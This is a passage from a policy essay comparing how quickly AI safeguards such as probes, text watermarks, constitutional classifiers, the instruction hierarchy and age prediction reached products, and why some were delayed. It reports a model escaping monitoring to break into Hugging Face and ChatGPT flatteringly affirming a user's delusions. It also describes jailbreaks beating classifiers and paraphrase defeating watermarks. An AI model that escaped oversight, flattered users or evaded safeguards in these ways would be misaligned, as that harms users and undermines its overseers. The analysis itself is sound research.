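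The researchers acknowledge that publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards defeated each method they tested at least some of the time, and that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. They studied only what users type, not what the model answers. Many of their results have wide error bars, so they could not recommend one design over the others.

Google put probes into Gemini anyway. The engineering problem was real, but it explains a delay of only about a year. Researchers at Anthropic proposed a probe for long prompts in 2025, using a running average, and in January 2026 Google reported that probes were in its product. The extra work was worth doing, because the version of Anthropic's design that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts. The probe did not have to stop every attack, because a filter that takes little compute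 and stops many attacks is useful alongside other safeguards.

### Watermarks on production servers

Text watermarks face a similar gap between laboratory and product conditions. To save time, companies often generate text by speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the tokens up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one and discards the rest. The replacement follows different probabilities from the draft, so a watermark built for ordinary generation may not mark it properly. In tests at Meta, such replacements made up about a third of the text.

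Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, measured how speculative decoding affects watermark detection in 200-token answers from an open model, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Under ordinary generation, the detectors for SynthID-Text and textGrain each detected 89% of watermarked answers. With speculative decoding, detection fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain. OpenAI's technical report on textGrain gives its own method for speculative decoding, which kept detection at 84% but produced 5% fewer tokens per round. Detection of Meta's new watermark fell only from 91% to 89%, with no loss of speed. Meta has its own product to promote, but the drop in the older schemes follows from how they work.

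A quality test on single answers can also miss a loss of variety. In *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (机器之心) names this as one reason for OpenAI's delay. Aaronson's scheme produces repeated answers, which hurts a customer whose software generates several answers and keeps the best one. According to Jiqizhixin, the hard part was measuring how much of the model's freedom the mark uses up, not adding the mark, and textGrain's entropy budget makes that measurement.

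These are the best arguments that OpenAI's 2023 prototype was not a finished product. Neither problem would have shown up in a detection rate like 99.9%.

### What textGrain detects

OpenAI's own results for textGrain are also modest. Its detection rates of 80% and 95% were for psychology passages, and Rijo reports that OpenAI called detection for mathematics "substantially lower" without giving a percentage in the text. *EntroBench*, by Qin, Tu and colleagues, compared eight other watermarks on seven tasks and found that they also performed inconsistently as the freedom of word choice varied.

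Editing does more damage than subject matter. The most widely quoted figure is a fall to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. It comes from a test in which OpenAI replaced words with synonyms in 400-token texts. Fan (樊, 2026) gives the full series in the China Science Daily article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*.

| Words replaced with synonyms | Texts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
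| 25% | 17% |

A rough calculation shows why the fall is so steep. With a four-token window like SynthID-Text's and random replacements, a token keeps its evidence only if it and the four before it are unchanged. If 10% of tokens are replaced, 0.9^5, or 59%, keep their evidence. If 25% are replaced, only 0.75^5, or 24%, do. Most texts can't pass the same threshold with a quarter of their original evidence. OpenAI may use a different window, which would change these percentages.

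Replacing a quarter of the words by hand is tedious, and a student who did it carefully would have done some of the work, but an AI model without a watermark can replace them in seconds. Xiang Li, lead author of OpenAI's technical report, told Fan that textGrain is mainly useful against people who copy and paste text unchanged. In a summary quoted by Rijo, OpenAI said that strong performance under ideal conditions "does not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

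Anthropic's watermark has similar limits. In documentation quoted in a United Nations University analysis, the company acknowledges that the mark may not survive heavy editing, paraphrase or translation, and that very short passages contain "too little text for a reliable signal".

Rival companies report better figures, though under different conditions. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from December 2026, describes a watermark that the company's detector found in 91–95% of 256-token outputs at a target false positive rate of 0.1%, a higher rate than textGrain's with a similar loss of variety. Like Meta, Mistral was comparing its own product with competitors'. None of these results means that the watermark is hard to remove by having the whole text reworded.

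### How many alarms are true

The base-rate problem that Phan and colleagues described also applies to textGrain's figures of 80% detection and 1% false positives. If a publisher checks 10,000 submissions, of which 100 carry the watermark, the detector flags 80 of those and 99 of the 9,900 without it, so more than half of its alarms are false. A teacher who uses the same detector on 100 essays, 20 of them watermarked, gets 16 true alarms and about one false alarm.

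The balance changes again if the marked texts have had a quarter of their words replaced. The table uses OpenAI's 17% for that case.

| Texts checked | Detection rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, of which 100 marked | 80% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10,000, of which 100 marked | 17% | 17 | 99 | 15% |
| 100, of which 20 marked | 80% | 16 | 0.8 | 95% |
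| 100, of which 20 marked | 17% | 3.4 | 0.8 | 81% |

At the teacher's false alarm rate, a school that checked 100 such essays every week for 30 weeks would wrongly flag about 24. That supports Srinivasan's doubts about a 1% rate in education. An essay that raises no alarm wasn't necessarily written by a person either, since four of the 20 marked essays pass unnoticed even without editing.

A stricter threshold would make the publisher's alarms much more reliable. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about 10 of the 9,900 innocent submissions would set off an alarm. If the detector still found 89 of the 100 marked ones, as textGrain's did in Meta's test under ordinary generation, about nine alarms in ten would be true. However, the detector would miss more marked texts that are edited, short or mathematical. Base rates are therefore a good reason to choose the threshold carefully and to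 treat an alarm as a reason to look further, but they don't rule out a useful setting.

### The 2023 classifier and the worry about stigma

The style-based classifier that OpenAI offered to the public in 2023 was a weak detector. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, it recognised 26% of AI-written texts in a difficult test set and wrongly labelled 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, it would correctly flag about five of the 100 essays in the teacher's class and wrongly flag about seven. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

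This happened around the time the watermark became ready, so managers had a recent example of what could go wrong. That example is a better argument against publishing another unreliable detector than against the watermark, which was far more accurate on unedited text.

Style-based detectors may since have become fairer to people writing in a second language. *A flag is not a verdict*, a web article, summarises a later study in which three of four tools produced no false positives and the earlier fairness problem did not reappear. However, the tools missed a lot of AI text. After software reworked the text to sound more human, one tool's detection rate fell to 22.5% and another's to 2.5%.

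Better accuracy doesn't remove OpenAI's worry about stigma for non-native speakers, because a watermark can also mark writing that is mostly the person's own. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that Anthropic's watermark marks text Claude has only proofread, although the EU law exempts that kind of help. Li told Fan that textGrain can't distinguish proofread text from generated text either. It tests whether the words match the key, not who came up with the ideas.

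### The study for the European Commission

Companies have a stake in whether their technology is judged ready, so an outside assessment is useful. The European Commission commissioned one from Giovanni Puccetti, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, who finished the manuscript in January 2026. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026) compares five kinds of method, including watermarks, signed metadata, logs of generated text and style-based detectors. It measures them against the qualities the AI Act requires, such as robustness to editing and resistance to forgery.

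Puccetti found that the methods come close to meeting each requirement separately, but no single method meets them all. The main conflict is between surviving edits and resisting forgery. A watermark that survives small changes also survives malicious ones. Someone could change the dose in a marked answer about a medicine and pass off the result as the AI company's advice, because the detector would still find the mark. A digital signature can't be forged, but it is easy to remove and works only in file formats that can carry it.

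Using both a signature and a watermark helps, but an attacker can still remove the signature and then edit the watermarked text. Puccetti also found that no method lets a single detector work across companies unless the companies and regulators agree on how to do it.

These findings support the companies' caution, but Puccetti also concluded that marking takes little computing power compared with running the model and doesn't significantly reduce the quality of the text. He recommended watermarks and metadata as the main methods for general-purpose chatbots, possibly with logs and style-based detection. He considered current techniques effective enough to use despite their weaknesses.

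### Problems with the detector and problems with the mark

Most of the weaknesses described here, such as missed texts, false alarms and misread results, can do harm only once someone runs the detector. A company could therefore have marked its text in 2023 and kept the detector to itself or shared it with a few researchers. OpenAI chose a similar arrangement in October 2026, despite the known limits of detection.

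A watermark can be worth adding even if hardly anyone can check it yet, because a company can improve its detector later but can't add a watermark to text that people have already copied and published. Mistral's new detector, for example, found more marked answers than Meta's official detector did on the same text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee designed a test for textGrain that uses the existing token scores, and its rate of missed texts falls faster than that of OpenAI's detector as texts get longer. If ChatGPT's text had carried a watermark since 2023, researchers could now use better methods to study how much of it had ended up in scientific papers or product reviews, for example.

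The engineering explanation also doesn't account for the timing of OpenAI's release. The weakness to paraphrasing that OpenAI cited in 2024 was still there when it released textGrain in 2026, so the weakness could justify never releasing a text watermark but can't explain why the release came when it did. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, Goedecke (2026) argues that the weakness can't be fixed, because text has no spare detail in which to hide a signal and even a weak model can reword it. If he is right, a company that waited for a robust text watermark would never release one.

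Variety and speed are more convincing as causes of delay, since textGrain improves on the earlier method in both, but it is hard to say how much of the delay they explain. Google accepted somewhat less variety between answers when it put SynthID-Text into Gemini in 2024, so the problem did not rule out a release. Jiqizhixin reports that the statistician Weijie Su, the textGrain report's corresponding author, joined OpenAI at the end of May 2026. OpenAI announced textGrain just over four months later. Su and Li had already studied watermarks for years at the University of Pennsylvania, so those four months do not cover all the work. Still, much of their earlier research was public and concerned OpenAI's own earlier scheme, and the company could have asked for help with it sooner.

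## The view that companies hold back what customers dislike and rivals omit

A company has little reason to hurry to engineer a feature it expects to drive customers away. Aaronson gives this as the main reason for OpenAI's decision not to release its watermark. He calls it a "collective-action problem", meaning that everyone would be better off if all the companies acted together, but a company that acts alone loses customers.

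Willison reached a similar conclusion in August 2024. He thought a watermark might make sense if ChatGPT were the only tool of its kind, but several companies sell capable models, so a determined cheat can pick one without a watermark. A watermark on ChatGPT alone would therefore be ineffective and would still put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

Losing even a few customers could make OpenAI's watermark less effective, depending on who leaves. If only determined cheats switch to a rival, OpenAI loses little money, but its watermark won't help teachers catch the people they most want to catch. It would still work on people who copy and paste from the chatbot they already use.

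### Why neither company marks its text

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell similar chatbots and each must decide whether to watermark its text. The invented numbers below show how much each gains or loses compared with a market where neither watermarks. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B marks | B does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks** | 1, 1 | −9, 5 |
| **A does not mark** | 5, −9 | 0, 0 |

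If both companies mark, each gains 1, perhaps because the public trusts chatbots more. If only one marks, it loses 9 as customers leave, and its rival gains 5. The rival's gain is smaller because some of the customers who leave use chatbots less instead of switching.

If B does not mark, A loses 9 by marking and nothing by not marking. If B does mark, A gains 1 by marking and 5 by not marking. A therefore does better without a watermark whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So neither marks and both end up with 0, although each would gain 1 if both marked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to cooperate doesn't solve it, because each company gains 4 more by breaking the promise while the other keeps it.

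### When a joint announcement could be enough

The result changes if a company gains only 0.5, rather than 5, from being the only one without a watermark.

| | B marks | B does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks** | 1, 1 | −9, 0.5 |
| **A does not mark** | 0.5, −9 | 0, 0 |

If B marks its text, A now gets 1 by marking its own and only 0.5 by not doing so. Once both companies have a watermark, neither has a reason to drop it. But a market without watermarks is also stable, because the first company to add one still loses 9. This is an assurance game, in which each company is willing to act if it is sure the other will. A credible joint announcement could therefore get both to mark their text.

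The announcement would have to be very credible. If A thinks B will mark with probability q, A can expect q − 9(1 − q) from marking and 0.5q from not marking, so marking is better only if q is above about 95%. But if few customers would switch, the loss from going first would probably be smaller as well. With a loss of 2 instead of 9, A would need to be only 80% sure that B will mark.

In August 2026, Anthropic assured its customers that other developers that had signed the same Code of Practice would also add watermarks, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). A customer who believed this had less reason to switch to one of those companies.

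### How many users would switch, and to what

The choice between the two tables depends on how many users would switch to a rival that doesn't mark its text. OpenAI's 2023 survey doesn't measure this, because people who use ChatGPT less may write more themselves, or may use a rival for essays and ChatGPT for everything else.

It also matters whether unmarked models remain available once the large companies have agreed. A reader of Aaronson's blog pointed out that people can run an open model without a watermark on their own computer, paying only for hardware and electricity. Another reader, Alex Selby, noted that such a model only has to be good enough to reword a better model's answers, so too many models would qualify for a regulator to control. If enough customers left for open models, two companies that both marked their text might each lose 2 instead of gaining 1. Neither would then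 want a joint announcement, because both would be better off without a watermark.

Companies might also gain little from a common watermark, even if no customers left. Aaronson's academic colleagues have been "begging" him for a way to detect AI use by their students, but providing one earns OpenAI no money. If most of the benefit goes to teachers and readers, the companies have no shared interest in an agreement and would act only if a law or public pressure gave them a reason.

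Some evidence suggests that OpenAI saw a benefit in common rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, mentions its work with lawmakers and other companies to support state laws on content provenance in Florida and California. A company that fears acting alone has good reason to support a law that also binds its rivals. But a provenance law can cover images and leave out text, as California's did, so this support doesn't show that OpenAI wanted everyone to watermark text.

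A company can reduce the loss from going first by limiting who can use the detector. Google did this when it put a watermark into Gemini. Aaronson calls the watermark an "admirable decision" but writes that the restriction made it of limited use to his colleagues. Customers have less to fear from a mark that their teachers and employers can't check, but the mark is also less useful to the public.

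### How a fine changes the choice

A fine for leaving out the watermark can change the companies' choice even if many customers would switch. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the effect depends on the size of the fine.

| Fine for not marking | A's better choice if B marks | A's better choice if B does not mark | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Do not mark | Do not mark | Neither marks |
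| Between 4 and 9 | Mark | Do not mark | Both mark, or neither does |
| Above 9 | Mark | Mark | Both mark |

A fine of 4 cancels what a company gains by stopping marking while its rival continues, and a fine of 9 cancels what it loses by marking its text before its rival does. A fine between the two turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each company does better to mark its text if the other does. With a fine of 6, A would mark its text if it were more than 60% sure that B would too. A moderate fine combined with a public commitment can therefore be enough when neither would be alone.

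These figures are expected fines, so if a company sees a one in four chance of having to pay 40, that counts as 10. The fine also has to apply to B. If it applies only to A, a large enough fine will make A mark its text, but A will still lose its customers to B.

When a company can turn a watermark on by region, a regional law changes its choice only for customers in that region. OpenAI turned textGrain on by default in the EU but not worldwide, which fits this pattern.

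### Marginal-risk clauses in safety policies

Companies apply similar reasoning to much greater dangers than cheating on essays. Their safety policies describe the safeguards a model needs once it can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Some of these policies contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what already exists, while absolute risk is all the danger it poses.

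OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced a clause in April 2025 that applies when another developer releases a system with a "High" or "Critical" ability, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that ability. It must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

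OpenAI's justification is that its safeguards can prevent less harm once a rival releases an unsafe model. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack and OpenAI's safeguards stop 90. That prevents 90 attacks if no other model can help, but only 10 if 80 of those 90 people get help from a rival's unguarded model. Legitimate customers face the same number of mistaken refusals in both cases. But preventing ten attacks may be well worth some refusals, and not every attacker will find the rival's model or get it to work.

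The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak on its own. If the rival's safeguards stop 20 of the 100 attackers, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 90 to stopping 25 and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. OpenAI's safety advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary launch. The clause's three conditions do not apply to this routine comparison.

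The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI still applied the framework to its new model Astra, which *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI, describes as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

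OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for EU and Californian law, contains no marginal-risk clause. Under it, OpenAI does not release a model with unacceptable risk unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. But for the EU, this document is only a public summary of a fuller one, and OpenAI continues to use the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, attributes the new approach to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and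 the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally," the company writes of the recommendations. An appendix adds promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
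| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The promise to match careful competitors follows the logic of the assurance game, since Anthropic will accept the drawbacks of waiting if it is confident that the others are careful too. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances, which the company says it would strongly consider.

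In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It therefore weakened its promise because of what rivals might do. But a company that expects to break an unconditional promise under pressure is more honest if it says so in advance.

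In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points to a partial safeguard, which is that Anthropic's new risk reports should be candid about a model's absolute risk even when rivals' models are just as dangerous and its marginal risk is therefore low. Without that information, every company could truthfully report that it adds little risk while the total remains high.

European regulators have accepted marginal-risk clauses within limits. The European Commission's AI Office discussed them on 17 July 2026 with companies that had signed the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, which is separate from its code on marking content. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* also covers the meeting. According to Uuk's summary, the Office said companies could invoke such clauses "only in exceptional circumstances and under appropriate evidentiary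 and procedural safeguards". These remarks don't define "exceptional", but they suggest that a company would have to justify its decision to someone outside it.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI also argued for common rules, saying that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. The company proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed limits. A joint commitment, as in the assurance game, would replace each company's separate decision.

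Companies do sometimes accept such costs alone. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and required new monitoring for its most capable models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring uses probes and adds roughly 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated its abilities, which would mean that competition wasn't the reason for the gap.

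OpenAI never needed a marginal-risk clause to leave out its text watermark, because the Preparedness Framework didn't require one in the first place.

### Users' reasons for objecting

A company that leaves out a feature its customers dislike may be acting in good faith. OpenAI's 2023 survey showed that many users feared false accusations, and that fear was legitimate. A reader of Aaronson's blog described running their wife's children's book through Pangram, a detector that doesn't rely on watermarks. It labelled the first chapter entirely AI-generated and many of the others a mixture, although the reader could see no difference in style. A literary agent who trusted that result might have rejected the book. A watermark detector would be much less likely to make this mistake, but someone who has had this experience has good reason to distrust any detector.

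Users may also worry about privacy. Another reader predicted that companies would eventually put user IDs into their watermarks, whatever they promise now. Anthropic says its watermark contains no identifying information and can't be traced to a person or a chat. Aaronson agreed in the comments that a watermark could contain the model's name and a few more bits, and he found a timestamp an interesting idea. Customers therefore have to trust the company about what the watermark contains.

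Other reasons deserve less sympathy. One commenter guessed that about 80% of users dislike watermarks because they want to pass off AI text as their own, but gave no evidence for the figure. Businesses can have a similar motive. Uuk relays evidence cited by Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge that people engage much less with media once they know AI produced it. A publisher that loses readers this way is harmed, but only because its readers learned something they cared about.

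An optional watermark is useful to some customers. Claremont Graduate University in California runs an open model on its own hardware and plans to have students use only that model for programming and research assignments. Mahesh Balan, who described the project on Aaronson's blog, said the university would use a watermark to check that students' work came from this model and not another.

If every company had to mark its text, one that worried only about losing customers to rivals with unmarked text would have little reason to object, but one that believed watermarks harmed its users would object as strongly as before. OpenAI's regional default doesn't show which motive is behind it, since either could lead a company to mark text only where the law also binds its competitors.

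## The view that safeguards ship when a launch depends on them

A safeguard can also go unused without anyone deciding against it. Before a release, a company's engineers, computing power and managers' attention go to the work it must finish before launch. A tested safeguard that isn't part of that work may have no team responsible for adding it to the product. It is then delayed, even if customers wouldn't mind it and most of the engineering is done.

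If this view is right, a safeguard that a launch depends on should ship quickly even when it is imperfect, expensive and annoying to customers. The other two explanations don't predict that. Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse are the best documented case.

### From paper to product in four months

In early 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied safeguards to what a model could do. One threshold covered models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These models needed stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic explained that the same requirement applied to a model it could not yet confirm was far enough below the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes its research as part of the company's commitments under this policy.

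In a two-month trial of the first prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but Anthropic found that the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical. The revised version, which the company described in January 2025, let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written attacks, compared with 86% for the unguarded model. Anthropic then invited the public to attack it for a week in February. On the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions in the test, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged to be universal.

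Anthropic deployed the classifiers anyway with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, just under four months after the paper. The gap is some months longer if counted from the first prototype, but that version failed the company's own requirement that the system be practical to run.

The launch condition was slightly looser than it sounds. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the stricter protections, but could no longer rule it out. The company had decided after the previous model to have them ready early, partly so it could start finding and fixing problems. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic kept the option of removing them if the model turned out not to need them.

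OpenAI's watermark and Anthropic's classifiers were both imperfect, but only Anthropic had a model waiting to be released. OpenAI treated its watermark's known weaknesses as a reason for caution. Anthropic knew that people could get past its classifiers, and it released them with rewards for anyone who reported a new weakness and a plan to retrain within days or weeks.

### How the second version became cheap

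In January 2026 Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which compares four designs on the same measures. The older system's compute use is set at 100.

| Design | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers (older system) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
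| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious cases (final system) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Arithmetic explains most of the last drop in compute. In the third design, the small classifier runs on every exchange and uses about a third as much compute as the large one, which runs on only about 10% of exchanges. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the large one, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the previous figure.

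Wrongful refusals fell by about a third in the table's like-for-like comparison, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a larger drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the earlier figure was an increase of about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The computing figures are more consistent. The first study put the extra computation at 23.7% of that needed to run the model, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% Anthropic reports for the new system.

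No launch needed this second version, because the first already met the policy. The policy may still have helped indirectly by requiring Anthropic to run classifiers on its most capable models. Anthropic was then paying for them in every conversation, so a cheaper design saved money immediately, which it would not have done if the classifiers had not been in use.

### What a deadline does to quality

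Making a launch depend on safeguards can delay the product and draw staff from other teams, as happened with Fable 5. When Anthropic released the model, it said it had spent months improving the safeguards and that they were now "robust enough for a general release". In the final month, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

The biology classifier was still crude. Dangerous and beneficial research can look alike. For example, scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic therefore launched with almost all biology questions going to the weaker model, and said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it, which produced the 85% cut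 in handovers in August 2026. Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still got the weaker model after the update.

The deadline got a safeguard into the product sooner than if the company had waited to make it more precise, but the imprecision made the product worse for people with harmless biology questions. A launch condition requires a company to have a safeguard but gives it less reason to make that safeguard pleasant to use, at least until customers complain.

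### A safeguard that customers wanted

A safeguard can get into a product quickly without a formal requirement. In April 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which describes a method of training a model to rank the instructions it receives. Instructions from the business that built an application take priority over those from its users, and anything the model reads on a web page or in another program's output comes last. That July, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, its first model to use the method.

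OpenAI's published safety policy did not make this safeguard a condition of release, but OpenAI could also sell it as a feature. A shop that builds a customer service assistant on OpenAI's model wants the assistant to follow the shop's rules when a customer tries to override them. The safeguard went from paper to product in three months, faster than Anthropic managed with a launch condition. The third explanation therefore needs a qualification, because safeguards that paying customers want can ship quickly without a launch condition.

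### The classifiers for emotional reliance

OpenAI had less reason to hurry with a set of tools it published in March 2025 with the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied how often people used the chatbot for emotional support and whether this was associated with loneliness or dependence. They wrote 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation. One checks, for example, whether the chatbot has called the user by a pet name.

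Five broad classifiers check for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. The other twenty check for more specific signs, and run only if a related broad classifier finds a match. This saves a lot of work because most conversations have little emotional content. The researchers made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations, or about 12 per conversation, without anyone reading the conversations. They found that very heavy use was associated with more signs of dependence, and that a small group of users accounted for much of the emotional content.

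OpenAI therefore had a tool that could run on a large volume of real conversations, and it knew which users to look at first. But it could not simply have used the tool as an alarm. Phang and colleagues had checked each classifier only against a small set of internal examples, and they meant the results to describe patterns across many users, not to judge individual conversations. Their usual method also exaggerates problems in long conversations, because one flagged message flags the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly flag about 63% of conversations with 100 messages.

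In October 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published an analysis in which he ran the classifiers on a real case. That May, ChatGPT had convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Their conversation lasted 300 hours and exceeded a million words. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and that more than 90% of the messages affirmed how unique he was.

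These figures are shares of messages, so the problem with long conversations doesn't inflate them. But they are hard to interpret without a comparison, because chatbots agree with most people most of the time, and the same classifiers might also give high scores to long, harmless conversations. Adler also knew the outcome before he ran the classifiers.

Adler's stronger point is that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem, but their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", as he told Nolan (2025) in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*. Brooks had also described the psychological harm to OpenAI's support staff in several messages. They sent mostly generic replies, which included advice on personalisation settings. OpenAI didn't need a classifier to notice a customer who was reporting the problem himself,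 so technical limits can't be the whole explanation. It seems more likely that nobody had the job of acting on such reports.

OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards with help from mental health experts. When Adler's analysis appeared, the company had not said whether it used the published classifiers. It could screen conversations as they happened, because it describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time as part of its work against child sexual abuse material.

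OpenAI did eventually add emotional reliance to its pre-launch tests. In May 2025, after withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, the company admitted that its launch tests had not measured flattery. It promised to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a release. In October, seven months after publishing the classifiers, it reported estimates of how many users showed signs of emotional attachment or a mental health crisis, and said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

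### Age prediction and the promised computing power

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was building a system to estimate whether a ChatGPT user was under 18, so that teenagers would get a more restricted version. It began introducing the system in January 2026, with the European Union to follow. The system uses signals such as account age and the times of day when someone is active, and adults wrongly classified as teenagers can prove their age.

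Four months is quick, but the reason is less clear than with Anthropic's classifiers. ChatGPT had been available for years without age prediction. The parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI announced age prediction on the day of a US Senate hearing about chatbots and young people. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would allow erotica for verified adults once it had better age checks. Age prediction was therefore a condition for a planned product, but the legal and political pressure came first. OpenAI had not published a successful test when it made the announcement, so nobody outside the company can say how long the technique had been ready.

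The Superalignment team is a different kind of case because OpenAI promised it resources, not the release of a particular technique. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never received anything close to 20%.

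The promise covered four years and the team lasted ten months, so OpenAI could have given the team little compute without strictly breaking its promise. But the team needed the same chips as every OpenAI product, and no product depended on its research. Leike later joined Anthropic and is an author of both papers on Anthropic's classifiers.

### The delays side by side

The table starts the clock at the first success that the developers made public or that insiders later described.

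| Technique | First successful test | First product use | Delay | Launch condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | About 4 months | Yes, under company policy, applied as a precaution |
| Their successor | December 2025, on real traffic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported January 2026 | Probably weeks | No, but it made a required safeguard cheaper |
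| Instruction hierarchy | April 2024 | July 2024, GPT-4o mini | 3 months | No |
| Probes for long prompts | 2025 | Gemini, by January 2026 | Up to a year | Not stated |
| Age prediction | Not public, announced September 2025 | January 2026, ChatGPT | 4 months from announcement | For adult content, not for ChatGPT itself |
| Emotional-reliance classifiers | March 2025, for research statistics | None confirmed by October 2025 | At least 7 months | No |
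| OpenAI's text watermark | 2022 to 2023 | October 2026 | 3 to 4 years | Not before the EU's duty applied in August 2026 |
| Superalignment computing power | None, promised July 2023 | None, team dissolved May 2024 | Does not apply | No |

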